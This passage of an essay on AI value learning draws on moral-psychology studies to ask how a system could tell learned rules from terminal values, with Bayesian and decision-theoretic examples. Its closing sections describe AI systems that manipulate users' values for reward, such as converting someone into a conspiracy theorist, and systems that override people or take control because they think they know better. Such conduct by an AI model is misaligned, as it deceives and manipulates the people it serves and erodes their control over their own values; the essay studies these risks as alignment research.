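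Nichols and his coauthors studied a different distinction, between rules that forbid only causing an outcome and rules that also forbid letting it happen. People inferred the narrower kind of rule after seeing just one violation, in which someone caused the outcome on purpose. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have noticed that most rules they know are of this kind and expect the next one to be similar, though an inborn bias could also explain the result. Either way, someone can acquire a rule against an act very quickly without learning what the rule is for.

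### Teaching children to condemn aliens

With most adult condemnations, we have to guess where the rule came from. In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions* (2017), Rottman, Young and Kelemen avoided this problem by teaching children something new. They showed 120 seven-year-olds from the Boston area 12 pictures of aliens doing odd but harmless things, such as covering their heads with sticks or sprinkling blue water into a puddle. After each picture, the child said whether the act was "wrong" or "OK".

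The children were in four groups of 30. One group heard only what the aliens were doing. For the second, the experimenters sprayed the room with a foul smell. In the third group, an adult called each act "really disgusting", and in the fourth, "really angering".

In a second study, 30 more children heard principles instead of emotions. An adult told them that an act hurt others, was unfair, hurt the aliens themselves or was weird. Half of these claims suited the act. The other half did not, such as "It really hurts others when Kulvaws paint their faces white". About three months later, 28 of the children came back and judged the same pictures for a new experimenter, who made no claims about the acts.

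| Group | Odds of answering "wrong", relative to children who heard no claims | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foul smell | 1.9 | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| "Disgusting" | 2.9 | 1.2 to 7.0 |
| "Angering" | 3.1 | 1.3 to 7.3 |
| Principles, three months later | 2.4 | 1.1 to 5.4 |

Just after hearing the principles, children condemned an average of 7 of the 12 acts, while those who heard emotional claims condemned about 4.5. Unsuitable principles had as much effect as suitable ones. By the second visit many verdicts had softened, but about two-thirds of the individual answers were unchanged. The comparison in the last row is less secure than the others because it is between two separate samples of children.

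The children's explanations are more revealing than their verdicts. Only 6% of explanations from the "disgusting" group mentioned disgust, and 9% from the "angering" group mentioned anger. About half of all explanations for "wrong" verdicts in the first study appealed to harm to others or to unfairness, though no adult had mentioned either. In the second study, children at first tended to repeat the principles they had heard, except for weirdness. Three months later, their explanations no longer matched what the adult had told them and resembled those from the first study. An interviewer who met them at that point would hear about harm and might classify them with Nora.

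Rottman and colleagues think the children were probably making up plausible reasons, since the pattern of explanations was the same in every group. But they compared the groups' explanations for "wrong" verdicts and for "OK" verdicts separately. If the word "disgusting" led children to see harm in more of the pictures and condemn them for that reason, they would give more "wrong" verdicts, but the mix of explanations for each verdict could stay the same. To rule this out, the experimenters would have to ask directly, for every picture, whether the act hurt anyone. The second study also taught some harm beliefs directly, by telling children that certain acts hurt others. Its claims about weirdness come closest to teaching only a rule.

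### Would it be wrong if the authorities allowed it?

Psychologists have a test that seems to separate rules from deeper objections. Elliot Turiel built it from two conditions that some philosophers had set for moral judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the moral/conventional distinction. If a child says that it is wrong to push someone off a swing, the interviewer asks whether it would be wrong at a school where the principal allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another country. Turiel counts the judgment as moral if the child says "still wrong" both times. If permission or a change of place would make the act acceptable, he counts it as a judgment about convention. Most children can draw this distinction by age four.

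Judgments about incest are a problem for Turiel's theory. In 1991 he and two colleagues asked American high school and college students about it. Many answered that incest was wrong, that it would be wrong in other countries and that no law could change this. They typically appealed to what is psychologically normal, to the biological or religious order, or to custom, rather than to harm, justice or rights, which Turiel regards as the substance of morality. Turiel and his colleagues chose not to call these judgments moral, which the encyclopedia treats as a choice of terminology.

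Haidt, Koller and Dias looked for such judgments on a larger scale in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993). They interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from each of two social classes in each of three cities: Recife, a poor city in northeastern Brazil; Porto Alegre, a richer one in the south; and Philadelphia. The higher-status adults were university students. All the adults heard the stories about the flag, the broken promise to a dying mother and the family that eats its dead dog. They also heard one about a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret and one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it.

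For each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether it would bother the participant to see the act, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also described one country where people often perform the act and another where they never do, and asked whether both customs were OK or one was bad. The table gives average percentages for the five stories. The last column leaves out cases where the participant saw any harm or would not have been bothered.

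| Adults | Stop or punish | One custom is bad | One custom is bad (harmless and bothersome cases only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower status | 63 | 70 | 76 |
| Recife, students | 35 | 26 | 33 |
| Porto Alegre, lower status | 57 | 64 | 79 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34 | 29 | 28 |
| Philadelphia, lower status | 63 | 63 | 60 |
| Philadelphia, students | 19 | 14 | 10 |

Class made a bigger difference than country. Removing the cases of reported harm hardly changed the results, so these participants are much better evidence than American students that people like Tomas and Ruth are common. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether participants were bothered matched their answer about customs 70% of the time, while whether they saw harm matched it 56% of the time. In the permissive groups, seeing harm was the better predictor, at 66% against 55% for being bothered.

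Some participants answered as Tomas did. Lower-status adults in Recife justified 21% of their answers by restating the rule, compared with 4% among the students there. Answers to the two main questions could also support opposite conclusions. Of the Philadelphia students, 57% wanted someone to stop or punish the siblings who kissed, but only 17% thought a country where this was customary had a bad custom.

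Turiel's followers object that a question about punishment can't identify a moral judgment, because people also punish breaches of convention, and that Haidt and his coauthors never asked about authority. Berniūnas and colleagues later asked questions much closer to Turiel's, and again asked participants whether anyone was harmed. For many acts that participants themselves called harmless, they still gave the answers that Turiel counts as moral.

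Royzman, Landy and Goodwin suggested in 2014 that some people who answer "still wrong" have failed to imagine the change they were asked to imagine. In their study, people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. They proposed that this could explain the class differences in Brazil and Philadelphia. They did not compare social classes, so that explanation is speculative, but failure to imagine the change is a reasonable worry about any interview that relies on hypothetical questions.

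The test may fail with harmful acts as well. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) note that earlier studies had used only the kinds of harm children do in a schoolyard, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. They asked 1,635 people online about harms more typical of adults. In one case, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor, either in 2004 or 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and almost everyone approved of it. According to the encyclopedia, the answers departed dramatically from Turiel's pattern, although other researchers dispute the methods. It remains unclear whether the two questions identify a single kind of judgment.

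The questions reveal at most how widely someone thinks a prohibition applies, which does not separate Ruth from Tomas, because people can learn a rule of any scope. Tomas's parents may have taught him that incest is wrong everywhere, whatever anybody says, and then he will answer exactly as Ruth does. Nora will too, because she thinks incest damages families even where it is legal. A terminal value can also be local. A villager might want her village to keep its burial customs for their own sake and have no objection to what people do in the next valley.

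Answers to the question about other countries are also hard to interpret because people take agreement as evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone, as Ayars and Nichols found in *Rational learners and metaethics*. If Tomas has never met anyone who approves of incest, he may conclude that it is wrong everywhere without caring about avoiding it for its own sake. The question about authority works better if the interviewer names the authority the rule came from. Tomas got the rule from his parents, and a school principal or a parliament has no power over it, so the interviewer should ask what he would think if his parents took it back.

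### Asking about the rule itself

Suppose Tomas learns not only that his parents have changed their minds, but also that his church introduced the rule centuries ago to stop rich families from keeping their land to themselves. If he then stops condemning Julie and Mark, his verdict probably depended on trusting the church. If he still condemns them, he may have a terminal value. But he may also be acting out of habit, like the rat that presses the lever after it has eaten, or still believe what the church taught him, like the readers who held on to discredited evidence about firefighters.

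The children who learned about the aliens would be ideal participants for such a test, because we know where their verdicts came from. Experimenters could invite them back, tell half of them that the adult had made everything up, and compare the two halves. Neither study included this step. Since the children's explanations had come to differ from what the adult said, I suspect many would not connect the news with their verdicts.

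We could also ask whether the person wants to keep the rule. Many people refuse to drink juice that has touched a sterilized cockroach, yet few would mind if their reluctance disappeared overnight. An interviewer could ask Tomas whether he would give up his reaction to incest if he could do it painlessly, and whether he would teach the rule to his children. If he says he would gladly give up the reaction, the rule is probably a habit. Ruth would refuse to give up hers, because she cares a great deal whether siblings become lovers and would stop caring without it.

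But wanting to keep a rule doesn't make it a terminal value, since people keep many rules because they are useful. In the third study by Royzman and colleagues, 42% of the students held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. When these students gave a further reason for this view, the most common one, at 70.8%, was that breaking norms has bad consequences in general. Royzman and colleagues conclude that people committed to rules "all the way down" may be rare, at least among college students.

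The percentage comes from only about two dozen students, and the question may have inflated it. A student with a terminal value has no further reason to give, but may cite bad consequences because the survey asks for a reason. The finding is still important for interpreting Tomas, because if he is like most of these students, he does believe that harm would follow if people generally stopped keeping the rule.

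We can test this by applying the same method to the rule instead of the act. Suppose Tomas thinks there is a 0.5 chance that families would suffer if society dropped the rule, and gives that outcome a weight of 12. The product accounts for his entire condemnation of 6. News about one happy couple doesn't change it. But convincing evidence from societies that dropped the rule long ago might lower the probability to 0.1, and his condemnation should then fall to 1.2. If it stays at 6, it didn't depend on his worry about society.

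He could also trust rules in general without holding any belief about the rule against incest. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* cites earlier findings that people facing moral dilemmas come to rely more on whichever strategy, following rules or weighing good and bad consequences, has led to better outcomes for them. Someone whose own calculations have often gone wrong might sensibly stick to the rules he learned as a child. He would then condemn Julie and Mark because of a belief about his own judgment, which questions about incest probably wouldn't reveal.

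### When a taught rule becomes a value

Suppose now that Ruth grew up next door to Tomas, and that her parents taught her the same rule he learned, in the same words. Over the years she came to care about what the rule protects, and he did not. John Stuart Mill described this kind of change in *Utilitarianism*, observing that people first want money for what it buys and can come to want it for itself. A complete record of Ruth's childhood would show that her condemnation began as a rule, but not whether it is still only a rule.

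We also cannot dismiss a value just because somebody taught it. Most people learned from others to care about honesty, and we usually still accept that they value it. But an aversion that nobody taught may not be a value. Someone with an inborn fear of heights can want very much to be rid of it.

The study of habits does not settle whether someone has a learned rule or a terminal value, because the mechanism Cushman describes treats the value of an act as if it were a reward. We could say that the rat that keeps pressing the lever is making a mistake, since it wanted food, or that it has come to value pressing levers. The first description is more natural, but it assumes that the original goal is the real one. If we made the same assumption about Ruth, we would have to call every value she grew into an error.

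Many philosophers would let people decide for themselves which values are their own. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a desire is a person's own if she wants to be moved by it. An addict's craving is therefore his own if he is happy to have it, but not if he hates it. On this view, we should tell Tomas everything we know about where his rule came from and what it does, give him time to think, and ask whether he still wants to live by it. If he does, it is his value, however he got it. This test is attractive because it doesn't discount a value just because someone learned it from their parents, and it gives Tomas the last word about his own values.

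Gary Watson replied in 1975 that a desire about desires is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. Tomas has to judge his rule by some standard, perhaps that a good son respects his parents' teaching, and he learned that standard from the same parents. If we ask whether he endorses that standard, his answer will depend on another standard. He may also endorse the rule because of a factual belief, for instance that society would collapse without it, and then his endorsement doesn't show that he values the rule for itself. His answer is also behavior, and a value learner can interpret it only with a further assumption about when people's reflections are reliable.

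Research on habits gives this objection some support. Cushman cites evidence that the brain's habit system helps control which ideas enter and leave working memory, so the rule may influence what Tomas thinks of while he examines it. Crockett describes how people reflexively cut off a train of thought when it reaches something unpleasant, even if continuing would lead to something good. If Tomas is asked to imagine a world without the taboo, he may recoil at the first picture that comes to mind and report that he wants the rule kept.

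Reflection can still be useful evidence even if it isn't conclusive. It brings out reasons that we can check, and a person who has heard the rule's history and considered the alternatives is less likely to be reporting a reflex. But Tomas's answer should count for more if he says he would rather be free of the rule, because that goes against his upbringing and nothing he learned at home easily explains it. If he says he wants to keep the rule, he may be speaking for himself, or he may be obeying something else his parents taught him, that decent people do not reconsider such things.

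## Combining the answers and acting when doubt remains

No single answer shows why someone condemns an act, but several answers together can make one explanation much more likely than the others. We can combine them with Bayes' rule if we can estimate how likely each answer is under each explanation.

### Two answers from Elena

Elena has called the siblings' act wrong. A value learner considers it equally likely that her judgment rests on a belief about harm, like Nora's, a learned rule, like Tomas's, or a terminal value, like Ruth's. When the learner asks about harm, Elena says the act did no harm but was still wrong. The learner then tells her that the church that taught her the rule has withdrawn it, and she still condemns the act. The likelihoods in the table are invented.

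| Elena is like | Likelihood of "no harm, but wrong" | Likelihood of still condemning after the withdrawal | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Tomas | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The learner multiplies the two likelihoods in each row and divides each product by their sum, 1.23. The equal starting probabilities cancel. The likelihood of the second answer is only 0.5 for people like Nora because some of them would take the church's change of mind as a sign that the act is safe. On these numbers, Elena is probably like Ruth.

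Now suppose that people who believe in harm often deny it after an interviewer has argued with them, as Royzman and colleagues' students did. If 80% of people like Nora would then give the first answer, the likelihood of that answer for them rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The probabilities become 0.26 for Nora, 0.21 for Tomas and 0.53 for Ruth. Although Elena has said nothing new, the chance that a harm belief explains her verdict has tripled because the learner changed an assumption about how people report their beliefs.

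Repeating the question would not fix this. If Elena denied harm five times and the learner counted each denial separately at the original 0.2, it would put the chance that she is like Nora at about 1 in 4,000. But if she is only being agreeable, all five denials have the same cause and together provide little more evidence than one.

### Reporting a range

The likelihoods for the second answer are no more certain. Most people like Nora might keep condemning the act whatever the church did, because they would still think the act hurts people. Raising their likelihood from 0.5 to 0.9, while also allowing for pressure, gives probabilities of 0.39 for Nora, 0.17 for Tomas and 0.44 for Ruth. A learner that can't choose between these assumptions should report a chance of between 8% and 39% for a harm belief, and state which assumptions produce each figure.

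Economists have a well-developed practice for such cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss problems that more data of the same kind cannot solve, such as people not answering surveys. Suppose 80% of those who condemn the siblings answer a question about harm, and 60% of those who answer, or 48% of the whole group, say they expect some. The 20% who refused to answer might all expect harm, or none of them might, so the true share is between 48% and 68%. Surveying ten times as many people would leave the interval just as wide.

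Assumptions can narrow the interval. If the share among those who refused is within 20 percentage points of the share among the rest, the interval shrinks to between 56% and 64%. If the two shares are equal, the answer is exactly 60%. But stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, which Dominitz and Manski call the "law of decreasing credibility". They recommend trying a series of assumptions, from weak to strong or the reverse, to find an acceptable balance. They would probably also object to Elena's equal starting probabilities, since they think researchers often have little basis for choosing any.

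The same approach works for the strength of a condemnation. If Elena's C is 6, her p is between 0.1 and 0.4, and her h is between 5 and 10, harm accounts for 0.5 to 4 of the 6. Her rule and her terminal value together account for the remaining 2 to 5.5. If the learner cannot separate them, v alone could be anything from 0 to 5.5.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call this kind of range the feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it as all the reward functions under which the observed behavior is optimal or, for an imperfect person, falls short of optimal by an amount within stated limits. The set also depends on the assumed model of behavior, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines the behavior of several people,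 none of whom acts optimally. That would help with condemnations only if the people shared the same values, which Nora and Ruth do not.

A range can also be too wide. Dominitz and Manski call a decision-maker who disregards credible information a nihilist. The term would fit a learner that seriously considered whether Iris, who judged three taboo acts, secretly wants families to suffer. To exclude that possibility, the learner needs a normative assumption, which it should state along with its range.

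### Predicting verdicts in new situations

A range of explanations leads to a range of predictions when circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how wide that range of predictions is for an AI system observed in one environment. They assume that the system maximizes expected utility and that observers can measure this utility on a scale from 0 to 1. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about what each of its decisions leads to in that environment. Even these generous assumptions may not determine what the system will do in other environments.

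In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. Its developers then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has observed but imply that different treatments are best for the new patients.

| Model the AI may have learned | Chance of a good outcome with treatment 0 | Chance of a good outcome with treatment 1 |
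|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

We can't tell from the AI's behavior which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI may consider treatment 1 anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0. That is narrower than the full range from −1 to 1, but the AI could still prefer either treatment.

They also prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision after this kind of change, and they prove that observing the AI in more environments tightens the bounds. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, observers can't rule out any decision from its past behavior. The bounds also widen if the AI pursues something slightly different from what observers measure. If outcomes that measure as good are also good by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time, treatment 1 could be as much as 0.64 worse or 0.82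 better. If we don't know how the two standards are related, the bounds return to −1 and 1. A learner that has heard only Elena's verdicts is close to that position, because it is still trying to find out her standard.

Two more of their theorems show that observers can partly infer how much harm the AI thinks its decisions do, but not whether it considers them fair. For example, if 70% of patients recover with the usual treatment and 60% with a new one, a grounded AI must believe that the new treatment harms at least 10% of them and at most 40%. Fairness here means that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Whatever the AI does, it could believe that its decisions are perfectly fair or that there is a large disparity.

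Nora should be even harder to predict, because she may have false beliefs about incest even in familiar cases, whereas the AI has correct beliefs about its treatments. If a learner has to predict her verdict on siblings who grew up apart and met at forty, it should give a range or ask her.

### Four choices and what they cost

The learner eventually has to recommend something. Suppose it advises Elena on how to vote on the ban and has good evidence that the practice is safe. It can defer to her verdict and recommend keeping the ban, or treat her verdict as a mistake and recommend lifting it. It can also ask more questions first, or recommend a compromise, such as ending prison sentences but still forbidding marriage.

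The table gives invented losses for how badly each choice would serve Elena by her own values, where 0 is best. Someone like Tomas always loses something, because keeping the ban holds him to a rule he might be glad to lose, and lifting it unsettles him. Asking adds a loss of 2 and, we assume, reveals the true explanation, so the learner can then make the best choice. The last three columns average the losses using the probabilities from the two calculations above and from a third case, in which other evidence has made a harm belief 80% likely and each of the other explanations 10% likely.

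| Choice | Like Nora | Like Tomas | Like Ruth | Average, denial accepted | Average, pressure allowed for | Average, harm belief 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer (keep the ban) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Discount (lift the ban) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Ask first | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Compromise | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

If the learner accepts Elena's denial of harm, it should defer. If it allows for pressure, it should ask, or recommend the compromise if the loss from asking exceeds about 2.4, perhaps because the vote is tonight. It should discount her verdict only when she very likely holds a harm belief. So the assumption about how people report their beliefs affects the recommendation as well as the probabilities.

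A learner that doesn't trust its probabilities can use other criteria that Dominitz and Manski describe. If it chooses the option with the least bad worst case, it will compromise, and its loss will never exceed 3. If it minimizes its largest regret, it will ask, which is never more than 2 worse than the best choice for the same kind of person. Decision theory does not establish which criterion is more intelligent. Both choices look fairly safe because only three explanations remain. If every reward function were still possible, no policy could guarantee a regret below half the worst possible regret.

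*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyzes when a robot should act, do nothing or let a person decide. If the person is rational and the robot is unsure what she wants, letting her decide is always best. If she makes errors and the robot is certain what she wants, it is never best. If she makes errors and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on how large her errors and the robot's uncertainty are. In 1,000 simulated cases, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of the person's wishes never let her decide, which is another reason for a learner to keep a range of estimates.

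However, the errors in this model are random slips between options that seem about equally good. The robot also learns one overall utility for each option without separating the person's beliefs from her tastes. It would therefore treat Nora's false belief as part of what she wants, and deferring to her would seem ideal.

Whether to defer should also depend on how well the other decision-maker would do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents built on language models. Nora knows better than the learner what she cares about, but she may know less about the facts. Deferring is most valuable before an irreversible step, because less can be corrected afterward.

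Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make the case for discounting in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They prove that a robot with a correct model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by inferring her preferences than by always following her orders. If the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, it disobeys too often and may do worse than an obedient robot. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it needs to. A value learner whose model leaves out terminal values would treat everyone like Ruth as confused, so it is safer to include an unnecessary explanation than to omit a necessary one.

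Expected regret can also help the learner decide whether to ask a question, as *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes for ordinary conversation. When the learner allows for pressure, its best immediate choice is the compromise, with an average loss of 2.8. Knowing the explanation would reduce this to 0.4, so a reliable answer could lower the average loss by up to 2.4. A question doesn't help if Elena would answer it the same way whatever her reasons, and asking her a sixth time whether there was harm would probably help very little.

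The compromise resembles a method in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which chooses the action that is least unacceptable across conflicting moral theories. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers a stricter test, under which a policy is unambiguously desirable if every reward function the person might have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If the ban is already law, doing nothing means keeping it. The compromise then fails the test because it is 3 points worse than the ban for someone like Ruth. Only keeping the ban passes, although that is the worst outcome for someone like Nora. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only option that passes their test.

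### When correcting a belief changes a value

The learner could also try to change Elena's mind. Correcting a false belief would help someone like Nora, but a system allowed to do this may also change what people value, and its designers may unintentionally reward it for doing so.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original standards, each showing is worth −100. But the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later one at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if it has at least three chances to show him a theory. Judging everything by Bob's original standards would prevent this, but it could also hold people to views they would have had good reason to abandon. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets for such a system and find flaws in all of them.

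Their model combines a person's beliefs, preferences and emotions in one changeable "cognitive state". That makes it hard to specify that, for condemnations, beliefs should follow the evidence but the system should not tamper with values. A system that always followed people's original states would never correct Nora's fear, while one that accepted whatever state they ended up in could talk Ruth out of her values.

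Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding a person as putting her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. This definition separates beliefs from values because it holds her reward function fixed. Talking Ruth out of her condemnation therefore counts as an override even if she later says she is happy with her vote, whereas showing Nora sound evidence lowers her regret.

We can apply the definition only if we already know the person's reward function. A system that mistakes Ruth for someone like Nora will calculate that persuading Ruth lowers her regret, and will not recognize that it is overriding her.

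Even a system that has probably understood Ruth can expect to gain by overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a formula. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose Ruth can achieve a total reward of at most 10 over 100 days by her own values. The system could instead give her a new desire that is so easy to satisfy that she gets the maximum reward of 100. It is 95% sure that her behavior should still be judged by her original values, which would give her new behavior a score of 6. Overriding her then has an expected value of 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 100 = 10.7, compared with 10 for leaving her alone.

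If she also makes mistakes, the system has another reason to take control, because it could make her act perfectly on her own values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument against blind obedience.

Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism has no concept of self-determination, so it can't distinguish between ways of changing someone's mind. Suppose one system gives Nora a study and time to think about it, while another implants the same correct belief in her brain as she sleeps. She acts the same way afterward in both cases, so her regret is equally low and, by the formalism's definition, neither system has overridden her. But if she refuses to read the study and the first system respects her refusal, her mistake may keep causing high regret, which the definition counts as an override.

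*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead describes a robot that tries to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. In simple models, such a robot asks for confirmation because it expects people to make mistakes. It also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to people, so that they can plan. A system that discusses moral questions could similarly commit to presenting evidence only when asked. That would protect Nora's right to refuse the study, though she might never learn that she was wrong.

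Designers can at least check whether a correction affected more than the belief. Suppose Nora's condemnation falls from 6 to 1 after she talks with the system. If p fell from 0.6 to 0.1 and h is still 10, only her belief has changed. If p fell to 0.2 and h to 5, her condemnation still falls to 1, but she now cares half as much about broken families. An interviewer could detect this by asking her, before and after, how bad it would be if an inheritance quarrel split a family. Comparing her answers would not show whether she minds the change, and the system may have influenced her opinion on that too. So the system should ask her beforehand which kinds of influence she would accept.
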